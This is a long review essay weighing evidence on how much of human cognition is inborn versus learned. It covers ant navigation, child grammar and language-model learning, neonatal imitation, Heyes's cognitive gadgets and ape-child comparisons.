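Tooby and Cosmides see the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", each suited to a problem such as recognising faces, finding food or watching for predators. They argue, in part, that a completely general learner could not manage on its own. Success means something different in choosing food than in choosing a mate, so a learner with no inborn standards would have nothing to aim for. Learning can also come too late, since an animal that has to find out by trial and error that leopards are dangerous will probably be killed in the process.

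These arguments strongly support inborn guidance, but they do not show that it must consist of separate programs for thinking. Inborn goals and alarms could also direct a general learner.

Carruthers defends specialised learning systems. He counts universality, usefulness to our ancestors, and early appearance with little chance to learn as evidence that an ability is innate. He begins with animals. A Saharan desert ant wanders looking for food and then heads straight back to its nest across featureless ground. As it walks, it tracks its direction by the sun and estimates its distance from its steps. This is learning, because the ant acquires new information about where its nest is, but the method works only for navigation. Mice can also track changing chances of reward about as well as an ideal statistical reasoner.

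Carruthers concludes that nativism is "massively true" of the human mind to the extent that it resembles the minds of other primates. The animal evidence refutes the view that all learning is the gradual strengthening of associations, but it is less of a problem for Cannell, who allows for inborn circuits and complicated reward machinery. An ant has no cortex, so its navigation cannot show what the human cortex contains at birth.

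Spelke's research on core knowledge is more directly about people. In one experiment, she and Linda Hermer tested children between about 18 months and two years old in a small rectangular room with three white walls and one coloured wall. Each child watched someone hide a toy in a corner next to the coloured wall. An adult then covered the child's eyes, turned the child around several times, and uncovered the child's eyes to let them look for the toy.

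In a rectangular room, a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right has the same shape as the corner diagonally opposite, so only the coloured wall shows which of the two holds the toy. The children searched these two corners about equally often, as if they had registered the shape of the room but ignored the colour. Rats behave similarly. Spelke takes this as evidence for an inborn system that represents the geometry of places and that young children use on its own to regain their bearings.

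The children had spent well over a year in houses full of rectangular rooms, so they might have learned to rely on shape. An experiment with chicks makes this less likely. Chiandetti and Vallortigara reported in 2008 that chicks raised in circular enclosures were as good at using the shape of a rectangular enclosure as chicks raised in rectangular ones. But Learmonth, Newcombe and Huttenlocher found in 2001 that toddlers do use landmarks to find a toy in larger rooms. There is therefore good evidence that sensitivity to geometry does not require experience of corners, but weaker evidence that the system excludes all other information.

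Researchers test younger infants by measuring how long they look, since infants look longer at events they did not expect. An infant might see ten objects go behind a screen and ten more join them. If the screen lifts to reveal only ten, the infant tends to look longer than if there are about twenty. Carruthers interprets such results as evidence of an inborn sense of approximate number.

Byrnes is cautious about experiments like these. Developmental psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because flashing lights and music can also make babies put their tongues out. By three months, a baby has also had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Finally, the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, has its own circuits for vision and movement, so core knowledge could be inborn even if the cortex began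 with none of it.

### Grammar that children do not hear

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous, concerns knowledge that children seem to have without having heard enough to learn it. It runs as follows:

1. Children come to know a certain fact about the grammar of their language.
2. The speech they hear includes no examples that would teach them this fact directly.
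3. A general learner could not work it out from the other things they hear.
4. Children must therefore start with some knowledge or bias that leads them to it.

Carruthers gives an example from research by Leddon and Lidz. In "Sally knew how proud of herself Jane was", "herself" can only mean Jane, but in "Sally knew which picture of herself Jane put on the wall", it can mean either Jane or Sally. Children know this difference by the age of four.

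To see whether children could have learned it from examples, Leddon and Lidz searched a collection of speech addressed to children. They found more than 10,000 relevant phrases, with words such as "which" and "how", and none contained a word like "herself". This is good evidence that such examples are rare, but it does not prove that a child never hears one. If the true rate were three in 10,000, a sample of that size would still have about a 5% chance of containing none, and a child who heard 100,000 such phrases would hear about 30 examples. To learn from one, the child would also have to notice from the situation that "herself" meant Sally.

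The claim that a general learner could not work out the answer is much harder to defend. The child hears plenty of other sentences that show how phrases fit together and what "herself" can refer to, and a good learner might combine this evidence. Ruling this out would require showing that no general method could succeed, but linguists usually consider only a few.

Experiments with invented languages avoid some of this uncertainty because researchers control everything a learner hears. Takahashi and Lidz played 18-month-olds an artificial language with statistical clues about which words belonged together in phrases. None of the sentences contained a phrase moved to a new position. The infants still distinguished new sentences in which a whole phrase had moved from those in which the moved words did not form a phrase. They may have been born expecting the words of a phrase to move together,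 or they may have learned this from their native language.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that children have some helpful bias, not that the bias is specific to language. Chomsky himself credited children with a rich universal grammar in the 1960s, but by 2002 he and his colleagues were considering little more than an innate expectation that words form phrases within phrases.

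### What language models show

Large language models learn to predict text and can write fluent, grammatical sentences, although nobody programs the rules of grammar into them. Carruthers accepts that they prove linguistic ability can come from associative learning alone. This refutes the strongest version of the poverty argument, which holds that no learner could acquire a language from examples without built-in grammar.

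It does not show that children learn this way, because the models see far more language. Carruthers cites estimates that a young child hears between 3 and 11 million words a year, or 12 to 44 million by age four. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is several hundred thousand times as much.

Models trained on less text are a fairer test. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition for researchers, allows at most 100 million words, about as many as a child with very talkative parents hears in nine years. The 2025 rules also limited models to ten passes over the text. The best BabyLM models have picked the correct sentence more than 80% of the time when given pairs that differ in one point of grammar, where guessing would get 50%. A great deal of grammar can therefore be learned from an amount of language that a person might hear.

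Small neural networks do not always generalise as children do. In 2023 Yedetore and colleagues trained networks only on speech addressed to children and tested how they turned statements into questions. The networks' answers fitted a rule based on word order better than the correct rule, which depends on phrases. Children may have a bias towards phrase-based rules that these networks lacked, or they may gain something from seeing what people are talking about.

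McCoy and Griffiths showed in 2025 how a network could acquire such a bias before it is trained on a real language. They first trained it on many artificial languages, adjusting its starting weights until it could learn a new one from a few examples. The network could then also learn aspects of English syntax from ordinary sentences. Its advantage came from a prior in the starting weights, so a neural network's success at learning language is not necessarily evidence against innate biases.

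Carruthers adds that children learn words differently from language models. Most uses of a new word leave its meaning unclear, but occasionally an adult says it when the situation makes the meaning clear. The child guesses what the word means and keeps the guess if it fits the next clear use. This may be a real difference, but it concerns vocabulary and does little to show that children have innate knowledge of grammar.

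### Reading

Reading is hard to explain with either specialised inborn modules or uniform, general learning machinery. Humans could not have evolved a module for reading, because writing is too recent and too few people could read for most of its history. Yet learning to read produces a specialised region in nearly the same place in most readers, on the underside of the left hemisphere towards the back. Its position is similar in readers of English and Chinese.

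The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains this with his theory of neuronal recycling. On this theory, a new cultural skill takes over cortex that already does something similar, and the properties of that cortex limit what the skill can be like. The reading region lies in a part of the visual system that recognises detailed shapes and is well connected to language areas. Dehaene suggests that writing systems have come to use shapes that this part of the brain recognises easily.

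In a 2016 study, Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The pattern of brain connections at five predicted where each child's reading region would later appear. The connections preceded reading, but five years of seeing and talking may have helped shape them.

A skill can therefore develop in the same part of the brain in nearly everyone without being innate, which weakens a common argument for modules. But the consistent location of the reading region is also a problem for the view that the cortex starts out the same everywhere. If it did, and connections made no difference, the region could turn up anywhere. Mountcastle's idea is consistent with this evidence, because he expected connections to determine what each area does. Those connections are part of the inborn machinery, even if they contain no knowledge of letters.

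### A blank learner with inborn teachers

Byrnes takes a position between Cannell and the defenders of modules. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum and takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It "learns from scratch", meaning that its first outputs are no more useful to the animal than random ones, although its learning rules and large-scale wiring are inborn. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It produces reflexes and sends the signals that guide what the learning subsystem learns.

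A cortex that learns from scratch need not be uniform. Byrnes says it could contain 50,000 different learning algorithms and still learn from scratch, though he doubts it has that many.

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, supports this picture in an essay for Asterisk. He thinks evolution has supplied many specific rewards besides food and warmth, such as rewards for play, exploration and social contact. Two species with similar learning subsystems can then learn very different things, because different things interest and reward them. For example, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another. These rewards also answer Tooby and Cosmides' point about standards of success, since each reward supplies one.

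Some rewards have to respond to things that no genome could specify. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires will feel ashamed, but the brainstem has no inborn concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A baby laughs when something is slightly alarming but safe, as in tickling. A Thought Assessor could learn which situations come before laughter, and so gradually connect the same reflex to jokes.

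Songbirds provide some of the best evidence for internal teaching signals. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. As it sings, certain cells respond according to how closely each note matches the memory. These cells release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. When the bird sings to a mate, the error signals fade. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. In mice, a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the brain's detailed evolved design were there. But those regions also regulate the body, and that might require many cell types anyway.

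Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the idea has helped him explain other facts about the brain. That is a reason to pursue the theory, but a flexible theory can seem to explain a lot even if it is wrong. His argument from randomness is easier to check. In several parts of the brain, huge numbers of tiny cells appear to mix their inputs partly at random, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in these connections. Whatever receives signals from these cells therefore has to learn what they mean.

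### Evolved starting weights

A learner can be useless at first even though evolution has built a lot into it. Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulated this with artificial neural networks in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint that eLife published with its reviews. Each network in a population inherited starting weights and then trained briefly on a task. The networks that did best after training became parents, but they passed on the weights they had started with, with small random changes. In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, each round passed on what the network had learned.

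In one task, networks had to learn the attributes of various plants and animals. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks were no better at it before training than the first generation had been, but they mastered it in 148 rounds of training, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, evolved networks did as badly as untrained ones, although their movements partly matched those of networks that could balance it.

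These networks would meet Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch because they were useless until they learned, yet their starting weights were far from random. Byrnes rejects the idea that evolution has pretrained the cortex, but a lack of useful behaviour at birth would not be enough to rule out pretraining. Researchers would also have to measure how quickly the cortex learns different things.

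The eLife editors called the study useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer found it implausible that a genome could carry a full set of weights, and asked for a comparison with networks that were briefly trained and randomly changed without selection, which is needed to tell how much of the faster learning came from selection. Another reviewer wrote that the method is largely a rediscovery of earlier work, including a 1987 model by Hinton and Nowlan, and suspected that the results depend heavily on the chosen settings. The researchers also evolved and tested the networks on the same single task, whereas natural selection has to prepare an animal to learn many things.

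## Whether the ability to learn from others is itself inborn

The ship's boy had to learn to steer by the compass from the man at the wheel. If most adult abilities come from culture, the ability to learn from other people may be the most important one a child has. But children might acquire this ability after birth, just as they later learn to read.

Learning from others has at least four parts. Children copy how another person's body moves (imitation), notice when someone is trying to show them something (attention to teaching), and choose whom to copy. They also come to understand what other people want, know and believe, which psychologists call "mindreading".

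### The case for inborn abilities

Michael Tomasello, who compared culture to a ratchet, thinks humans evolved a capacity for shared intentionality, which means forming a goal with someone else and attending to things jointly, with each person aware that the other is doing so. In 2006 he, Felix Warneken and Frances Chen had an adult play cooperative games with children aged 18 to 24 months and with three young chimpanzees. Partway through each game, the adult stopped playing. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to join in again, but none of the chimpanzees did. The difference is striking, but three chimpanzees is a very small sample, and the children had already spent more than a year playing with adults.

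Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed a theory of how infants attend to teaching, called natural pedagogy. As *The development of social learning* explains, it holds that infants are sensitive to signals, such as eye contact, that show an adult means to communicate. In a 2008 experiment, Atsushi Senju and Csibra showed six-month-olds videos of a woman turning to look at one of two toys. The infants followed her gaze if she had first looked straight at them, but not if an animation had drawn their attention to her head instead.

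The animation may have been a poor substitute for a lively person. In 2014 Joanna Szufnarowska and colleagues found that six-month-olds also followed a woman's gaze after she had looked down and shivered, which is not a teaching signal. Eye contact may therefore work by getting infants' attention rather than by signaling that a lesson is coming.

Joseph Henrich and other theorists of gene-culture coevolution expect natural selection to have favoured people who chose the right people to copy, such as the successful or prestigious. In 2012 Maciej Chudek, Henrich and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two adults. Bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored the other. The children's odds of later copying the adult the bystanders had watched were more than twice their odds of copying the other, though they had seen no evidence that this adult was more skilful. But by the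 age of three, the children had had plenty of time to learn that it is often useful to watch people who attract others' attention.

### Heyes's starter kit

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) argues that all four abilities are largely cultural. She uses "cognitive gadget" to mean a specialised way of thinking that children build with general learning mechanisms, using what they get from other people. She compares beliefs and skills to grist, and the mental mechanisms that work on them to mills. Most theorists of culture hold that people get the grist from others and the mills from their genes, but Heyes thinks they get many of the mills from others too.

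Reading shows that a way of learning from others can itself be learned. It gives people access to what earlier generations wrote down, and no one has genes for it. It also changes how the brain handles speech. In *Grist and mills*, Heyes describes a study in which literate adults showed more activity than illiterate adults in regions that analyse written words when they heard spoken words.

Something inborn has to get this process going. Heyes proposes a genetic "starter kit", much like a chimpanzee's but with a few adjustments:

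- People are more tolerant of one another and find social contact more rewarding, so children can get close to many potential teachers.
- Babies pay more attention to faces and voices. Newborns turn their heads further to follow three dark blobs arranged like a face than the same blobs upside down.
- General learning is more powerful. Humans probably form associations faster than other apes do, and learn more of them at once.

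Heyes originally counted improvements in working memory and self-control as inborn. After a commentary by Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel, she accepted that people might develop these, too, through learning and social experience.

Other animals provide evidence that learning from others does not need special machinery. Red-footed tortoises live alone in the wild, yet in the laboratory they can learn by watching one another. Among birds and primates, the species and individuals that learn well from others also tend to learn well by themselves. Social and individual learning therefore probably share their basic mechanisms. Humans may still have further adaptations, since they learn skills from one another, such as boat building, that tortoises do not.

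Heyes attributes most choices of whom to copy to attention. A learner who watches one person more than another learns more from that person, without first judging whom to trust. In Chudek's experiment, the bystanders may simply have drawn the children's attention to one adult. From the age of four or five, people can also follow explicit rules, such as copying the boat builder with the biggest fleet. Heyes thinks they learn these rules from others, partly because the rules differ between societies. Fijians, for example, are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education. But an inborn tendency to copy prestigious people would also produce different choices where prestige depends on different things.

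### Do newborns imitate?

Imitation looks hard to learn because a baby can see an adult's tongue but not her own, so she needs some way to match what she sees with what she feels. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies only a few weeks old could copy facial gestures. If they were right, humans are born with a way to make this match.

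*Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) tested whether young babies imitate, using 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. An experimenter showed them nine gestures, including a protruding tongue, an open mouth, a sad face and a clicking sound. The babies also saw a spoon coming out of a tube and a box opening. The researchers counted how often the babies made each gesture during each of the eleven displays. A baby who imitates should stick out her tongue more often when she sees someone else do it than during any other display.

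None of the nine gestures passed this test in the 64 babies included in the main analysis. The babies stuck out their tongues more when shown a tongue sticking out than when shown seven of the other displays, but they did it about as often when shown an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face.

A smaller study could also have found imitation, depending on which comparison it used. When Oostenbroek and colleagues compared responses to a protruding tongue with responses to an open mouth alone, the babies seemed to imitate at one week and at nine weeks. When they used a happy face for the comparison instead, the effect disappeared at every age. The study tested nine gestures at four ages, or 36 combinations. In 14 of these, the babies made the matching gesture significantly more often than during at least one other display, but in none did they do so for all ten others. A weak tendency to imitate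 could fail to meet this demanding standard.

Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed 11 flaws that they thought had biased the experiment against finding imitation. They reanalysed the data and found that the babies imitated tongue protrusion at all four ages. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) describes this reanalysis as statistically liberal, and reports that babies' imitation scores did not predict their later social behaviour. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* points out that most studies with negative results tested babies more than a week old. If imitation fades after the first few days, those studies would have missed it.

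In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 papers. On average, babies imitated, with a fairly large effect of 0.68 standard deviations. But the results varied greatly, and none of 13 differences in method, such as the baby's position or the length of the display, explained why. The researchers' institution did predict the results, and six of 16 research groups consistently found imitation. Studies with less precise measurements also reported larger effects, which often happens when small studies with negative results go unpublished. Several members of Davis's team had worked on the 2016 study, but leaving it out did not significantly change the average.

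Davis and colleagues conclude that the findings of newborn imitation either depend on some unrecorded feature of method or come from researchers' freedom to choose what to analyse and report. The best-supported gesture is tongue protrusion, but music and flashing lights can also set it off, so it is weak evidence for a general ability to copy. Still, showing that newborns cannot imitate would not prove that children learn to do it, because inborn traits can appear late, as puberty does.

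### Training people to imitate

Heyes proposes that children could solve the correspondence problem by ordinary association. A baby who watches her own hand close sees and feels the movement at the same time, and her brain links the two. For movements she cannot see, such as a smile, she gets the same pairing when an adult copies her, when she looks in a mirror, or when she and others do the same thing together. Once she has many such links, she can copy new sequences of familiar movements.

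The theory predicts that new pairings will change what people imitate. Adults do not usually imitate robots as much as they imitate people. But after Clare Press and colleagues briefly trained adults to make a movement whenever a robot made the same one, the adults imitated the robot as much as they imitated a human. Training can also link the sight of one movement to a different movement. In 2007 Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes trained people to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. Afterwards, seeing one finger move tended to prime the muscles of the other.

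Imitation also has the limits one would expect if people learn links for particular body parts. People who had watched someone press a sequence of keys could reproduce it with the same fingers, but not with their thumbs or with their hands crossed on the keyboard.

These experiments show that experience can rewire imitation, but most of them involved adults who could already imitate. Similarly, people who put on prism glasses soon learn to reach accurately, but this does not show that they originally learned to see. Carruthers and his fellow philosopher Aida Roige object that the evidence that people learn to imitate is also compatible with an innate learning system. In *Testing cognitive gadgets* (2019), Heyes grants that this is possible in principle. She favours her own theory because it predicted many of the results, while nativists fitted their account to them afterwards. This is a good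 reason to favour her theory of how the links change, but it does less to settle whether evolution designed the system that learns them.

The primatologist Andrew Whiten doubts that children get enough of the right experience to learn to imitate. He argues that parents spend most of their time feeding babies, changing nappies and cooking, so they rarely copy a toddler's arm movements. And a boy who clasps his hands behind his back like the men walking ahead of him cannot see his own hands. Heyes replies that the boy can combine movements he has already learned, but she agrees that researchers need to know more about children's everyday experience. Whiten also questions whether copying movements exactly matters much for learning to use tools, and Heyes agrees that it matters mainly for social behaviour, such as gestures and rituals.

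Twin studies do little to settle whether imitation is inborn. Heyes had reported that identical twins resemble each other in imitation no more than fraternal twins do, but she corrected this after the psychologist Marco Del Giudice pointed out the error. The study attributed about 30% of the variation in imitation at age two to genetic differences. But heritability measures differences among children, not machinery they all share, so neither result could show whether Heyes is right.

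### Talking about minds

Deaf children created Nicaraguan Sign Language at new schools starting in the late 1970s, and at first it had very few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. To study mindreading, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared people who had learned this early form with people about ten years younger who had learned a richer one. They tested whether each person understood that someone can act on a false belief, for example by looking for an object where it used to be.

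The older group did worse, even with ten more years to observe people and reflect on their own thoughts. Over the next two years, some of them learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs also improved. Heyes takes this as evidence that people learn to read minds through conversation, much as they learn to read print through lessons. The richer language also differed in other ways, so vocabulary alone may not explain the improvement.

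A 2003 experiment by Heidemarie Lohmann and Tomasello gives more direct evidence. They showed three-year-olds misleading objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower. Children who talked with an adult about what the objects seemed to be and what they really were became better at understanding false beliefs. Seeing the objects without this kind of talk did not help. This result is compatible with Tomasello's belief in an inborn capacity for shared intentionality, because that capacity could make such conversations possible.

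Some experiments with infants and apes are a problem for Heyes. The subjects seem to expect a person to search where that person falsely believes an object to be, although they have never had conversations about beliefs. The experimenters infer this from where the subjects look and for how long. Heyes suggests that simpler features of the scene, such as colours and movements, may guide their eyes, or that a separate, faster system is responsible. Either explanation would reconcile the results with her account of explicit mindreading, but if the faster system is inborn and represents beliefs, the starter kit contains more than she proposes.

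### What loads the first gadget?

The gadget theory seems to lead to a regress, because children who learn from others how to learn from others would need the ability before they could acquire it. Heyes answers that they begin with a simpler form of the ability. A baby who likes faces and enjoys getting a response will spend a lot of time with adults, and ordinary association can then develop the fuller ability. Gaze following could develop this way. If looking where an adult looks often reveals something interesting, the baby will do it more.

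Mindreading and language are a harder case, because each may require the other. Heyes thinks children learn about minds through conversation, but on a view associated with the philosopher Paul Grice, communicating already involves recognising what another person intends. Heyes relies on Richard Moore's argument that for basic communication, a child only has to grasp what others are trying to do and keep track of what they have seen. Once she can communicate in this way, conversation can teach her about beliefs.

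The regress also applies to history, since the first imitators had nobody to imitate them. They could still have watched their own hands and moved in time with others. Heyes suggests that the starter kit supported simple stone technologies for a very long time before gadgets began to develop. She proposes that around 250,000 years ago, changes in climate altered human populations, and groups with better ways of learning began to spread them to others. She acknowledges that researchers have not yet properly connected this proposal with the archaeological record.

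Heyes's answer shows that the regress can end, but it works only because she counts interest in people as inborn. She and her critics therefore agree that humans are born prepared for social life but disagree about whether this preparation includes specialised mechanisms for thinking.

### How learned abilities can become inborn

An ability can also begin as a learned skill and become more inborn over many generations. The philosopher David Papineau calls this genetic takeover. In *The Cultural Origins of Cognitive Adaptations*, he starts with the puzzle of how an ability could evolve if its parts are useless separately. Woodpecker finches in the Galápagos, for example, use twigs to dig out grubs. A gene that made a finch pick up twigs would not help if the finch never probed with them, so natural selection would not favour it.

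Learning removes this obstacle. If finches can learn the whole routine, a gene that makes one part inborn leaves less to learn, so a finch with that gene is more likely to master the rest. Selection can then favour each such gene separately.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated the process in 1987. In their model, a creature benefited only if all 20 of its switches were in the correct position. Genes fixed some switches, and the creature could try random settings for the others. If ten switches are left to set and the rest are already correct, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and a creature that makes 1,000 guesses has about a 62% chance of finding the right one. A gene that fixes one more switch correctly halves the number of combinations and raises the chance to about 86%. Without learning, the same gene would bring no benefit until all the other switches were correct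 too.

For complicated skills, trial and error may be too slow even with this help, so Papineau gives social learning a central role. If each animal has a 10% chance of discovering a skill, the chance that at least one of 20 will discover it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The others can then copy the discoverer, and genes that make copying easier become useful. Genes may make a skill easier to acquire without removing children's need for experience, so the skill is partly innate and partly learned.

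This process could have turned some gadgets into partly inborn abilities. Heyes has looked for signs of it, such as faster learning under natural conditions than under unnatural ones, but has found no convincing evidence. She suggests that these abilities have to track things that change too fast for genes to keep up, such as who the experts are or which gestures are in use. Papineau agrees that genetic control is an advantage only when conditions stay stable. But some conditions do seem stable across generations, such as the need to match other people's bodies to one's own.

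### Weakened instincts

In *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?*, Loeb (2025) proposes that evolution made room for culture by weakening instincts. He defines an instinct as an inborn, stereotyped behaviour in a given situation. Such behaviours work well in familiar surroundings but hinder new behaviours. When human instincts about mating, food and social rank weakened, people could organise their lives in many different ways. They also had to, because they could no longer rely on instinct for guidance.

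Loeb's examples include chemical signals detected by smell, which strongly influence mating and fear in many mammals but affect people only faintly. He also compares a newborn foal, which can walk almost at once using circuits in its spinal cord, with a child, who suppresses crawling and learns to walk slowly but can eventually learn to play football. The idea is attractive partly because it requires no new genes, since mutations can easily weaken what existing genes do.

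The examples show that humans are flexible, but not that weaker instincts came before culture. Once people could follow customs about marriage and food, natural selection may have acted less strongly to preserve the old instincts. Walking is also a poor example of culture, because children learn much of it by their own practice. And an animal that lost its instincts and could not learn replacements would be helpless. Loeb allows for this by proposing that genetic and cultural changes reinforced each other, so his theory adds to an account of social learning but cannot replace one.

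### The size of the bootloader

If Tomasello, Csibra and Gergely, and Henrich are all right, humans are born with several specialised mechanisms for learning from people, not just a general ability to learn. This inborn machinery could still be tiny compared with the culture people acquire through it. The theories require different amounts of machinery. A preference for watching people whom others watch could be a simple adjustment to attention, while shared intentionality requires some way to represent a goal as belonging to two people at once.

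On Heyes's theory, the inborn part is smaller, because children learn much of the ability to learn from others. Genetic takeover would make the inborn part grow over time, as genes came to supply some of what was once learned. On Loeb's proposal, inborn behaviour becomes weaker, but the genetic instructions don't necessarily become shorter, because a gene can have less effect and still be as long as before.

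The theories also differ on what a catastrophe could destroy. If the ability to learn from others is inborn, survivors who lost their tools and knowledge would still have the means to replace them. Heyes warns that wars and epidemics could wipe out people's ways of learning as well as their knowledge.

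## What separates human children from other apes

Children's skills for learning from others, whether inherited or built in infancy, may be the main thing that sets them apart from other apes. According to Tomasello and his colleagues' cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans differ from other apes mainly in how well they learn from others, communicate and work out what others intend, and only secondarily in general problem solving. Adults can do algebra and build bridges largely because they learned methods that other people had worked out. In *The Gap is Social*, Tomasello and Moll (2010) even claim that a child raised alone on a desert island would think much like an ape.

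The main alternative is the general intelligence hypothesis, which holds that larger brains make humans better at everything, from remembering to planning. It predicts that toddlers will beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of test. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that toddlers will be far ahead on social tests but roughly level on physical ones, because they have not yet had time to absorb much of their culture's knowledge about the physical world.

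### The same tests for three species

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children on the same 16 tasks. The children were two and a half years old and had been talking for about a year. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old and lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

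The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantities and causes. For example, subjects had to keep track of a reward as its hiding place moved, choose the larger of two amounts, or use a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution someone had shown them, communicate about hidden rewards, follow a person's gaze, and recognise what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

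| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' gaze and goals | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. Tomasello and Moll add that the correlations among the scores showed no general intelligence factor. Both results count against the idea that humans are better at everything.

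Children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, but they differed widely on some of them. Chimpanzees succeeded with the stick 74% of the time and children only 23%. Children did better at using a noise to find a hidden reward (85% against 61%) and at telling useful tools from useless ones (71% against 61%). Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, which would include both a person's intention and the thing rattling in a cup.

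The size of the social gap also depends heavily on one task, learning from a demonstration, which took only three trials. It is one of the three categories averaged to give the overall social score. Without it, the children would score about 69% and the chimpanzees about 49%, so the gap would shrink from 38 points to 20. This task tests the hypothesis most directly, but three trials are a small basis for so much of the result.

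Guessing could also have hidden differences on the physical tasks, because most of them allowed lucky guesses. Suppose one animal knows which of two cups holds the food 20% of the time and another knows 60% of the time. If both guess the rest of the time, they will score 60% and 80%, so a 40-point difference in knowledge becomes a 20-point difference in scores. Only a third of the social tasks allowed lucky guesses. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much more the species differ on social tasks than on physical ones, though guessing could not create the large social gap.

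### Human testers and two years of culture

The testers were human, which may have helped the children. A personal blogger at Thinking as a Hobby (2008) objected that the testers also spoke to the children, and guessed that the children would have done much worse if the testers had stayed silent. Herrmann and colleagues say that earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that apes did better with a member of their own species. They also measured how readily each subject approached new people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and shyness did not predict the subjects' social scores.

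This is a good answer to the suggestion that the apes were uncomfortable, but not to the point about speech. A child who has spent a year learning what adults mean when they talk could understand a lot from a friendly remark. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, which shows that social skill can develop without equally good physical reasoning. But dogs have evolved alongside people, so their success also suggests that the social tasks partly measure how well an animal understands humans.

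The children had also lived in a human culture for more than two years. Adults had pointed things out to them, shown them how toys worked and praised them for copying. Heyes's theory of cognitive gadgets, in which children build their social skills from this kind of experience, would predict much the same scores. The researchers chose children who were too young for school or reading, but they could not test them before they had any exposure to culture. The sanctuary apes had grown up in close contact with people too, though not as members of a human family.

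The study is therefore good evidence that toddlers are much better than apes at learning from people, but not that they are born that way. It also doesn't establish why older children overtake chimpanzees on physical problems. Herrmann and colleagues would attribute this to what children learn from others, but children's brains are also still maturing, and a single test at two and a half cannot separate the effects of learning and maturation.

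### A puzzle box with three stages

If children learn so well from others, groups of children should be able to build on one another's discoveries. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested this with a puzzle box. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

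In four groups of chimpanzees, one of 33 animals reached the last stage of the box in 30 hours, and four others reached the second. In four more groups, the researchers trained one female to solve the whole box, but this did not help the others much. No capuchin monkey reached the last stage in 53 hours. Among children aged three and four, 15 of 35 reached it within two and a half hours.

The children treated the box as a shared task. They told each other what to do ("push that button there"), copied one another's actions, and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. The chimpanzees and capuchins never instructed one another or voluntarily gave food away, and they copied less. Children who received more instruction and more gifts, or who copied more, tended to get further. All 15 who reached the last stage had at least one of these kinds of social support, while seven of the eight who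 solved nothing had none.

Dean and colleagues also looked for other reasons why the animals might have failed. Dominant chimpanzees did not monopolise the box, the others paid attention to low-ranking animals, and theft did not seem to discourage the animals. They also kept exploring after they had found the easiest reward.

Chimpanzees can still be reluctant to replace a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, most chimpanzees that had learned a laborious way of getting food kept using it after seeing a better one, and switched only when the researchers made the old method much less efficient. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) found that most three- to five-year-olds did switch. On Dean's box, each stage built on the previous one, so the chimpanzees never had to give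 up a method they had learned.

Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity directly caused the children's success. They argued that cleverness might explain why a child copies well, but not why other children help her. However, a child who is keen on the puzzle box may work harder at it and also attract more help. To find out whether the help was necessary, the researchers needed to test children alone.

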